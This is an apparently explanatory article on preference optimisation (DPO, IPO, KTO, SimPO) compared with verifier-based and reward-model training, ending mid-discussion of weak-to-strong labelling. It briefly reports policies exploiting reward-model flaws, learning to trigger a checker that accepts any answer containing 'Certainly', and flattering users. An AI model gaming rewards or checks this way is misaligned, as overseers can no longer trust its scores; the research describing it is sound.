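# Preference optimisation from weak signals without a reward model, compared with verifier-based and reward-model-based training

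## The three kinds of training and what counts as a weak signal

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between answers. A person or program marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like that one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the classic method, first fits a second network, the reward model, to the comparisons, and then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, trains the language model on the comparisons without a reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no comparisons because a program checks each answer against ground truth.

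Ground truth is often unavailable and careful human comparisons are expensive, so researchers have tried cheaper labels: a smaller model's judgments, the answer that most of the model's own attempts reach, or a rule of thumb such as "the bigger model's answer is better". These labels are wrong more often. A model trained on them may perform worse than one trained with a verifier or a reward model, and either the labels or the training method can be the cause.

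### Policy, reference model and sampling

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the answer's tokens. Researchers call the model the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that picks actions. Sampling means drawing each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can yield different answers. Training raises the probability of some of these answers and lowers that of others.

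Most recipes also keep a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy usually taken at the start of training. They add a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the copy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that without this penalty the policy may drift far from sensible text and exploit flaws in the reward model.

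Offline training uses answers that some model generated beforehand, while online training uses new answers that the current policy generates as it changes.

### Two prompts, three kinds of training

One example prompt is a maths question about the average speed of a train that covers 180 km in 2.5 hours, for which the answer is 72 km/h. Another example is an open-ended request to write a short note to a colleague whose project has just been cancelled.

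Under RLVR the policy samples, say, eight answers to the train question. A verifier extracts the final number from each, compares it with 72, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the term RLVR, used the older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) to turn these rewards into updates. PPO trains an extra network to predict how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network and compares each answer with the others for the same prompt:

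$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $G$ is the number of answers in the group. The advantage $A_i$ determines how strongly the update raises the probability of that answer if it is positive, or lowers it if it is negative. With two correct answers out of eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one of the eight is correct, it gets +2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success extra weight, and a variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

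A verifier can count the words in the note to the colleague or check that the note names the project, but it can't check for tact because there is no correct answer to compare the note against.

A reward model handles the note by way of comparisons. Annotators see two drafts and pick one, and the result is a preference pair: a prompt, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The usual statistical model of such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, gives every answer a hidden score $r$ and makes the odds of a choice depend on the difference between two scores:

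$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two drafts have equal scores, the annotator has a 50% chance of picking either one. If one draft's score is 2 higher, the annotator has an 88% chance of picking it. Fitting the reward model adjusts its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. The fitted scores therefore rank answers but don't show whether any of them is good.

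In a separate stage, an algorithm such as PPO trains the policy to earn a high average score, minus the KL penalty. The reward model can score any draft, including drafts unlike any the annotators saw. This is useful but also risky, because the policy moves towards whatever scores well. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model that is accurate on the original comparisons may be badly wrong about the answers the policy produces during optimisation. The same two stages work for the train question if the pairs rank a correct answer above an incorrect one.

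A preference loss trains the policy directly on the pairs. DPO uses the same data as a reward model would, as Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*. It widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, both measured relative to the reference model. That relative log-probability, multiplied by a constant, is the implicit reward, so the policy itself can score answers. The annotators' pair of notes goes straight into the loss. For the train question, someone samples several answers before training and pairs a correct one, 72, with an incorrect one. Standard DPO is offline, which saves compute because the policy generates nothing while it trains. DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, even though it has no separate reward network.

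### How a signal can be weak

A weak signal is a source of labels that are easier to obtain than ground truth but are either wrong more often or informative only about relative quality. A gold label comes from ground truth but can still be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives the example of a string-matching checker that may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2".

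Some signals contain random errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is actually correct. Suppose a checker randomly rejects one correct answer in five and accepts one wrong answer in ten. Correct answers then receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but correct answers still receive more, and the 0.1 offset cancels out because GRPO subtracts the group mean. Gupta and Joshi write the shrinkage factor as $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$, where $\rho^+$ is the rate of false acceptance and $\rho^-$ the rate of false rejection. As long as $J$ is positive, the average update is weaker but still in the right direction.

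Systematic errors depend on what the answer contains. Egashira and colleagues built checkers that accept anything containing the word "Certainly", or that reject correct answers written in English. An error rate measured before training is a poor guide to how often such a checker will err later, because the policy can learn to trigger the mistake or avoid it. If one answer in a hundred contains "Certainly" when training starts, nearly all may contain it by the end.

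Majority vote treats the most frequent final answer among the samples as correct. Its errors can be systematic within a prompt but unrelated across prompts. Suppose the policy tends to read "2.5 hours" as two hours and five minutes. Most samples then give 86.4 km/h, the vote marks that answer as correct, and drawing more samples doesn't fix the mistake. On the next prompt, the wrong majority may come from an unrelated slip. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the amount of harm depends on whether errors are related across prompts, since a single training update adds up the pushes from a whole batch. Unrelated errors largely cancel in the sum, while coherent errors, which push the policy in the same direction on many prompts, accumulate. A smaller model's labels fall somewhere between these cases, because its mistakes cluster on the questions it finds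 hard and it may well bring the same misconception to many of them.

Other signals are only relative, such as the rule that a larger model's answer beats a smaller model's. On the train question, the larger model may answer 75 and the smaller one 45. Both are wrong, and a verifier would score both zero, but the rule still marks 75 as the chosen answer. Training on this pair helps only if the difference between the two answers points towards something better than both.

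A signal can also fail to distinguish between answers on many prompts. A group in which every answer earns the same reward gives GRPO no gradient, and Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes. Majority vote cannot distinguish between samples that all agree, whether they are right or wrong. A rule that pairs correct with incorrect answers yields no pair if the samples contain only one kind. The missing signal does not push the policy in the wrong direction, but it removes the prompts that the policy always or never solves, so training concentrates on prompts that it sometimes solves.

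One source can have several of these defects. Majority vote is systematically wrong on some prompts and silent on others.

### Label source and training procedure

Published comparisons often set DPO on cheap pairs against GRPO with a verifier and read the difference as the price of cheap labels. The two runs differ in where the label comes from and also in how the policy trains on it. Either choice can vary while the other stays fixed:

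| Source of the label | Preference loss on pairs | Reinforcement learning on a score per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth verifier | DPO on pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer | GRPO with the verifier's rewards (RLVR) |
| Learned reward model | DPO on pairs that the reward model ranked | PPO against the reward model's scores |
| Weak signal | DPO on pairs that a smaller model ranked | GRPO with the majority answer in place of the answer key |

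Verifiers can be used with algorithms other than GRPO, and preferences with algorithms other than DPO. *DeepSeekMath* breaks training methods down into data source, reward function and algorithm, and it lists DPO with a correctness rule and GRPO with a learned reward model, the reverse of the now familiar pairing. Human comparisons can be used to train a model directly through DPO or to train a reward model first.

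The grid helps separate the effect of the labels from that of the training procedure. Suppose, as a made-up example, that DPO on weak pairs adds 6 points of accuracy and GRPO with a verifier adds 12. The 6-point gap could come from the labels, the procedure or both. If DPO on gold pairs adds 10 points, the labels account for 4 points of the gap and the procedure for 2. Using GRPO on the weak labels as the intermediate comparison could give a different split, because one procedure may tolerate a given kind of label error better than the other. The procedures also tend to differ in their data, since preference losses usually train offline and reinforcement learning online, although DPO can also train on fresh samples. Unless a comparison controls for this, some of GRPO's apparent advantage may come from fresh data.

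The middle row shows why the term "reward-model-free" can mislead. It means only that DPO uses no reward model during training. A reward model may still have ranked the pairs beforehand, in which case the policy learns that model's errors as it would any other label errors. The same holds for a large language model acting as judge, since Liu and colleagues observe that its verdicts can be used either to train a reward model or to optimise the policy directly. Knowing that a model was trained with DPO therefore reveals very little about the quality of its labels.

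### The share of gain recovered

A convenient measure of what weak labels cost is the share of gain recovered, the improvement from weak labels divided by the improvement from gold labels, with the same starting model:

$$\text{share of gain recovered} = \frac{\text{weak} - \text{start}}{\text{gold} - \text{start}}$$

Suppose a model solves 40% of a test set before training, 60% after training on gold labels and 55% after training on weak ones. The weak labels have recovered 15 of the 20 points gained with gold labels, or 75%. This ratio measures label quality alone only if both runs use the same procedure. Dividing the gain from weak DPO by the gain from gold GRPO would mix the effect of the labels with the effect of the training method, and the grid is meant to separate the two.

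*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) trained strong models on the labels of weak ones and reported a similar, older measure called the performance gap recovered. Its baseline is the weak supervisor's score rather than the starting policy's, so figures from the two measures are not comparable. If the supervisor in the example solves 50%, the same run recovers 5 of 10 points on the older measure, which is 50% instead of 75%.

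Both ratios mislead when the denominator is small. Suppose a model starts at 80%, and gold labels raise it to 82% and weak labels to 81%. The share is 50%, but on a test of 500 questions the sampling error of each score is about 1.8 points, nearly as large as the gain from gold labels. A rerun could put the weak result at 79.5% or 82.5%, and the share at −25% or 125%. The same problem arises in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), where a Mistral-7B supervisor scored 11.6% on the school maths set GSM8K and the Llama3-8B ceiling was 12.6%. A change of a tenth of a point in the trained model's accuracy therefore moves the recovered gap by ten percentage points. On another of the paper's benchmarks the supervisor beat the ceiling, which makes the ratio meaningless. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found the variations in its recovered-gap figures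 uninformative and reported plain accuracy in the main text. It is safest to report the starting, weak and gold scores next to any share.

### Qualities without a verifier

Weak signals are useful for more than saving money, because not every quality worth training for has a checker. Liu and colleagues note that verifiable rewards do not directly encode helpfulness, safety, tone or style. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) adds that even for reasoning tasks, outcome checks and step-by-step supervision are often hard to design or expensive to collect. Burns and colleagues consider future models whose work people cannot reliably judge, such as a million lines of intricate code. Human approval of such work would itself be a weak signal.

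The share of gain recovered needs a gold run in its denominator, so researchers can compute it only on tasks with ground truth, typically mathematics and code, where nobody has to rely on weak labels. No such figure exists for the note to the colleague, so any estimate of how much gain weak labels lose there is an extrapolation from problems like the train.

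## How a model learns from preference pairs without a reward model

### From a reward to a loss on pairs

RLHF trains the policy to earn a high reward while staying close to the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal and derived a loss that needs only the preference pairs. For a prompt $x$, the goal is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

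$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A smaller constant $\beta$ weakens this penalty and lets the policy move further.

The best policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

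The formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this formula into the goal gives $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The KL divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise, and $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, so $\pi = \pi^*$ maximises the goal.

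Suppose the reference model answers the train question correctly 25% of the time. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The formula multiplies the probability of correct answers by $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and that of wrong answers by 1. $Z$ is then $0.25 \times 7.39 + 0.75 \approx 2.60$, and the best policy is correct 71% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, it would be correct only 48% of the time.

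For a real language model, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

In the example, the log-ratio term is about 0.52 for a correct answer and −0.48 for a wrong one. Adding $\beta \log Z(x)$, about 0.48, to each gives the original rewards of 1 and 0. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both rewards and cancels. The log-ratio terms alone give 0.52 − (−0.48) = 1, the same difference as between the original rewards.

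The last step replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and adjusts its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l), \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, and the margin $m$ is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. The loss is the same as the one used to train a reward model, except that the policy's log-ratio replaces the reward network's score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this substitution loses no generality. For any reward function, there is a policy whose implicit reward differs from it only by an amount that depends on the prompt. That amount affects neither the predicted choices nor the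 best policy.

DPO and RLHF are equivalent only at the optimum. This equivalence also requires the Bradley–Terry model to fit the preferences perfectly, as Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) restate in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. When DPO trains on a finite set of pairs, its loss depends only on the probabilities of the two answers in each pair, whereas RLHF computes its KL penalty on answers the policy generates. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that no theory guarantees how much a fall in the DPO loss raises the expected reward.

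The pairs should also resemble what the reference model would write. When another model generated them, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a copy of the model being trained on the chosen answers and use that copy as the reference. This matters for weak signals because pairs that are easy to collect often come from other models.

### One pair with a right and a wrong label

The gradient of the loss gives the direction and size of each training step:

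$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so each step pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, with the same weight. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability, under the implicit reward, that the rejected answer is preferred. It is close to 1 when the rejected answer has a much higher implicit reward than the chosen one, and close to 0 when it has a much lower one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight can make the model degenerate.

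With $\beta = 0.1$, training might raise the log-probability of the chosen draft of the note to the colleague by 2 relative to the reference model and lower that of the rejected draft by 3. The margin would then be 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5, the loss would be about 0.474 and the weight factor would be about 0.38. At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero, so the loss is about 0.693 and the factor is 0.5.

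Swapping the label changes the margin to −0.5 and raises the loss to about 0.974 and the factor to about 0.62. The wrong label therefore produces a gradient about 1.65 times as large as the right one would. This ratio equals $e^m$, where $m$ is the margin under the right label, so it grows as the policy becomes more confident. At a margin of 3, the ratio is about 20.

However, random label errors don't necessarily reverse what the policy learns. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong across many similar pairs with the same margin $m$. The correct labels push the margin up with a force of $0.8\,\sigma(-m)$, and the wrong ones push it down with a force of $0.2\,\sigma(m)$. These forces balance at $m = \log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$, where the policy still prefers the better answer.

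This balance depends on right and wrong labels acting on the same features. If the errors follow a consistent pattern, there may be no right labels to oppose them. If training passes over the data many times, the policy can also memorise individual pairs, including mislabelled ones. Some versions of DPO correct the loss for an estimated error rate or give more weight to pairs with a clearer majority vote.

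### IPO and the bounded margin

A weak signal often gives only one label per pair, such as "A beats B", with no indication of confidence. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that if one answer always beats another, the Bradley–Terry model used in DPO requires an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy then gives the losing answer zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$, so the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy. A pair with a single label has the same effect, even if only 80% of annotators would have made that choice. They argue that RLHF is less affected because its reward model usually underfits such data, which keeps the difference finite.

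Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability of being preferred instead of its log-odds. A probability can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty keeps its influence. For each pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2, \qquad h = \ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l), \qquad \ell(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\ell(y)$ is an answer's log-ratio, and $h$ is the gap between the two log-ratios. The constant $\tau$ controls the strength of the KL penalty, as $\beta$ does in DPO. The derivation counts each pair in both orders, with a target of $1/\tau$ for the order in which the first answer wins and 0 for the other. The sum of the two squared errors is $(h - 1/\tau)^2 + h^2$, which is smallest at $h = 1/(2\tau)$.

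With $\tau = 0.1$, IPO's target for $h$ is 5. The two drafts above have log-ratios of +2 and −3, so their difference $h$ is already 5. IPO would keep it there, while DPO would keep increasing it. On many similar pairs with 20% wrong labels, IPO settles at $h = 3$ and DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ settles at about 13.9. With no wrong labels, IPO settles at 5, while DPO keeps increasing $h$ without limit.

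IPO doesn't protect the policy from an individual wrong label, though. Swapping the label on the two drafts makes $h$ equal to −5, which is 10 from the target. The pull of a squared error is proportional to this distance, so the pull is twice what it was at the start of training. DPO's factor rises only from 0.5 to 0.62 and cannot exceed 1.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) notes that IPO can also represent circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can represent such a cycle, and a group of weak judges may well produce one. IPO therefore suits hard or inconsistent verdicts. The original IPO experiments covered only bandit problems with a handful of actions, so they don't establish how much it helps a language model.

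### KTO and single answers

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, removed the need for pairs. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) takes its name from two psychologists who modelled how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Each training example is one prompt, one answer and a label of good or bad. With $r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, the loss is

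$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\big(1-\sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\big) & \text{if the answer is good}\\ \lambda_U\big(1-\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\big) & \text{if the answer is bad}\end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ replaces the missing second answer as the basis for comparison. It estimates the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, so a good answer's log-ratio must exceed the policy's general drift. Sampling new answers to measure the drift would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues match each prompt in a batch with another prompt's answer, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero.

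KTO can use a thumbs-up, a failed test or agreement with the majority answer as a training signal. It can also learn from a prompt on which every sample failed, which gives DPO no pair and GRPO no gradient. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for an imbalance between good and bad examples. KTO still outperformed DPO on Llama-7B when Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the good examples.

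KTO is less suited to signals that only rank one answer above another. If the larger model answers 75 km/h and the smaller one 45, KTO can use the pair only by treating 75 as good, although the correct answer is 72. Ethayarajh and colleagues converted their own preference pairs this way and called the assumption that the preferred answer is good naive.

KTO also differs from DPO in how it weights wrong labels. It weights each example's gradient in proportion to $\sigma(a)\,\sigma(-a)$, where $a = \beta(r - z_0)$. This weight is symmetric around zero, so with equal $\lambda$ a wrong label gets exactly as much weight as the right one would. The weight also approaches zero at both extremes. An answer labelled good at $a = -4$ gets a factor of 0.018, against a maximum of 0.25, while DPO gives a pair with a margin of −4 a factor of 0.98. KTO therefore largely ignores labels that strongly contradict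 the policy's implicit reward, many of which may be mistakes. It may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that KTO should do better on noisy or contradictory preferences and DPO on clean ones.

A 7-billion-parameter Mistral derivative scored 39.0% on GSM8K before preference training. After one pass over UltraFeedback, a large set of machine-labelled pairs, it scored 40.0% with DPO and 53.5% with KTO. KTO still reached 50.0% when trained on only one answer from each pair. It matched or exceeded DPO across models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. The existing datasets used in these experiments had unknown error rates, so the results are consistent with the explanation based on noise but don't rule out others.

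### SimPO and training without a reference model

The DPO margin measures change from the reference model, so it can be positive while the policy is still more likely to write the rejected answer. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen draft a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50. Training raises the first by 2 and lowers the second by 3, to −58 and −53. The margin is now positive, which DPO treats as the correct order, but the policy is still about 150 times as likely to write the rejected draft. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that even a perfect fit to the IPO objective leaves the rejected answer more likely if the reference model's log-probability gap in its favour exceeds the IPO target, $1/(2\tau)$. In this example the gap is 10 and the target is 5.

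Simple preference optimisation, which *SimPO* (2024) introduced, uses the policy's own likelihood as the reward. *MDPO* (2025), which applies it to mathematical reasoning, gives a loss equivalent to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)] - \gamma\big), \qquad s(y) = \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, so $s(y)$ is the average log-probability per token, which reduces the effect of length. The constant $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected answer's. If both drafts are 50 tokens long, the average log-probability is −1.16 for the chosen draft and −1.06 for the rejected one, so SimPO treats the pair as wrongly ordered and makes a large update to correct it.

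Dropping the reference model saves 70 to 140 gigabytes of memory for a model with 70 billion parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *SimPO* notes that DPO can save the same memory by running the reference model in a separate step, although standard implementations don't do this. The guide also warns that a policy can drift or collapse more easily without a reference model.

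SimPO trains on the same preference pairs as DPO but weights them differently, which may make some weak labels more harmful. At the start of training, DPO weights every pair by the same factor of 0.5, while SimPO gives more weight to pairs whose label contradicts the model's own likelihoods. If a weaker model supplied the labels, some of these contradictions will be the labeller's mistakes.

### Why the chosen answer can become less likely

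DPO, IPO and SimPO all train on a difference between two answers, and this difference can grow while both answers become less likely. Suppose the policy gives the chosen and the rejected answer a probability of 40% each, which leaves 20% for all other answers. After training, the chosen answer has 20%, the rejected one 2%, and all others 78%. The log-ratios are −0.69 and −3.0, so the gap has widened by 2.3 and the DPO loss has fallen, even though the policy now produces the chosen answer half as often.

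*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers even as the loss falls. The paper calls the displacement benign if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Both kinds occurred in experiments that trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. In the benign case, training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, while variants such as "yes" became more likely. In the other case, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and made "Yes" much more likely. The effect therefore doesn't require long answers or conflicting examples.

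This happens because the two answers are similar. A language model picks its next token by comparing an internal vector, its hidden state, with a vector for each token in the vocabulary. A preference update moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. The subtraction largely cancels what the vectors for "No" and "Never" share. The remaining direction may have little to do with "No" and can favour a token with the opposite meaning.

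For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure from the hidden states, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the sums of the hidden states over the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle h_w, h_l\rangle - \|h_w\|^2$$

A higher score means that the model represents the two answers in a pair more similarly. Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, grouped by score. Training on groups with higher scores reduced the log-probability of the chosen answers more, while training on groups with low scores increased it. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict these changes.

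Displacement did serious harm in an experiment that trained models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, a judge model marked refusals as better, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, although the only goal of the training was refusal.

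Breaking the ties at random gave similar results. Better labels on the same pairs would therefore probably not have prevented the fall, which suggests that the training procedure caused it. Using weak signals to choose between near-identical samples from one model is likely to produce many pairs of this kind.

The effect may be harmless in other settings. *AIPO* (2024) reports that a DPO variant improved its results over repeated rounds of training while the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fell. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success in general instruction-following that displacement is often benign there. The note to the colleague has many equally tactful versions, so it matters little if one becomes less likely. Displacement is riskier when most alternatives to the chosen answer are harmful.

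### What reduces the displacement

One remedy adds a direct incentive to write the chosen answer. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the extra likelihood term. Nathan Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this term keeps the chosen text likely in absolute terms as well as relative to the rejected text. In the GSM8K experiments, the log-probability of the chosen solutions fell during standard DPO, and the likelihood term was necessary for good results. Repeated rounds of training with the full method raised accuracy from 55.6% to 81.6%, so the gain can't be attributed to the likelihood term alone. Training the model only to imitate the chosen solutions did much worse, possibly because it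 raised the probability of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the chosen ones.

The likelihood term is risky when labels are weak, because its weight doesn't shrink as the margin grows and it applies equally to a chosen answer that is wrong. On the pair of 75 and 45 km/h, DPO raises the likelihood of 75 only relative to that of 45, while the likelihood term directly trains the policy to write 75. The term is better suited to a signal whose chosen answers are usually correct, such as a reasonably reliable majority vote, than to one that only ranks one poor answer above another.

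Another remedy is to filter out the most similar pairs. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of their refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. DPO on this subset raised refusal rates more than training on the full set with an added likelihood term, although the added term also kept refusal rates from falling. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusal rates dropped again when they kept more.

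Training on gold pairs avoided displacement too. Those pairs had human labels, but their answers also came from a varied set of models. The benefit may have come as much from more distinct answers as from better labels, and the result with random tie-breaking supports that explanation.

Switching to IPO does not prevent displacement. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO limits the ratio between two answers' probabilities but not the probability of either one, and Razin and colleagues found displacement under IPO. KTO directly penalises a fall in the probability of a good answer, but Ethayarajh and colleagues report that too high a learning rate still lowers the implicit rewards of both good and bad answers.

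### How the variants compare

Recent tests of IPO, KTO and SimPO under identical conditions are hard to find. *SimPO* and *KTO* each report an advantage for the method they introduce, but tuning can affect such results. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the best learning rate for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times that for DPO, so using the same rate for both can favour one of them. Most of their comparisons used DPO's default rate, so KTO's advantage there is less likely to come from tuning.

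Most of the recent evidence is narrower. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) studied models that flatter or side with the user. It compared DPO with and without the likelihood term and found that the term helped in that setting.

In *STAIF*, Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) kept the DPO form but compared one chosen answer with several rejected ones at once. To produce the rejected answers, they removed or inverted a requirement in the instruction and had a language model answer the altered version. For the note to the colleague, a rejected draft might come from the same request without the words "in an encouraging tone". The label depends on how the answer was produced, so nobody has to judge the tone of each draft. The researchers used this loss for subjective requirements such as tone on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, then trained the models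 with RLVR on requirements that a program can check.

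## Preference labels from a weaker model

DPO and its variants take the preference label on each pair of answers as given. For a task like writing a note to a colleague, one of the cheapest sources of labels is a small language model trained on a modest number of human comparisons. This section covers small models that only judge answers. Using weak models to write the answers as well is a different kind of weak signal.

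### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Later work on weak labellers builds on an experiment that Burns and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2023. They fine-tuned a small model on ground-truth labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. The larger model usually outperformed its supervisor, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalisation. They reasoned that a large pretrained model may already represent the task well, so the weak labels only have to elicit what it has learned.

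The formula for their measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR), is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

"Weak" is the supervisor's score, and the other two terms are the large model's scores after training on the supervisor's labels and after training on ground truth. A PGR of 0 means the large model only matches its supervisor's score, and a PGR of 1 means it scores as well with the weak labels as with ground truth.

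The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On language classification tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels. Adding a loss term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The results were much worse on preference data, where the model learned to predict which answers people preferred. Burns and colleagues call generalisation on this task "particularly poor", and even their best method fell far short of closing the gap. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports a PGR rarely above 20% for ChatGPT reward modelling, though it may be restating the original result.

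These preference experiments trained reward models but no policy, so they do not show whether labels that produce an inaccurate reward model also produce a poor policy.

### A labeller with 125 million parameters

In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) trained the policy too. Their main dataset was HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations in which crowd workers picked the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. About 100,000 training pairs remained after filtering by length. They kept the human labels for some pairs and removed them from the rest.

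The labeller was OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, fine-tuned on the replies that people had chosen and then trained with DPO on the human-labelled pairs. The trained labeller's implicit reward then scored both replies in each unlabelled pair, and the higher-scoring reply became the chosen one. A larger model was then fine-tuned on these chosen replies and trained with DPO on the newly labelled pairs.

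The comparison run trained the same larger model on the same pairs, but with the original human labels. Both runs used DPO, so only the labels differed.

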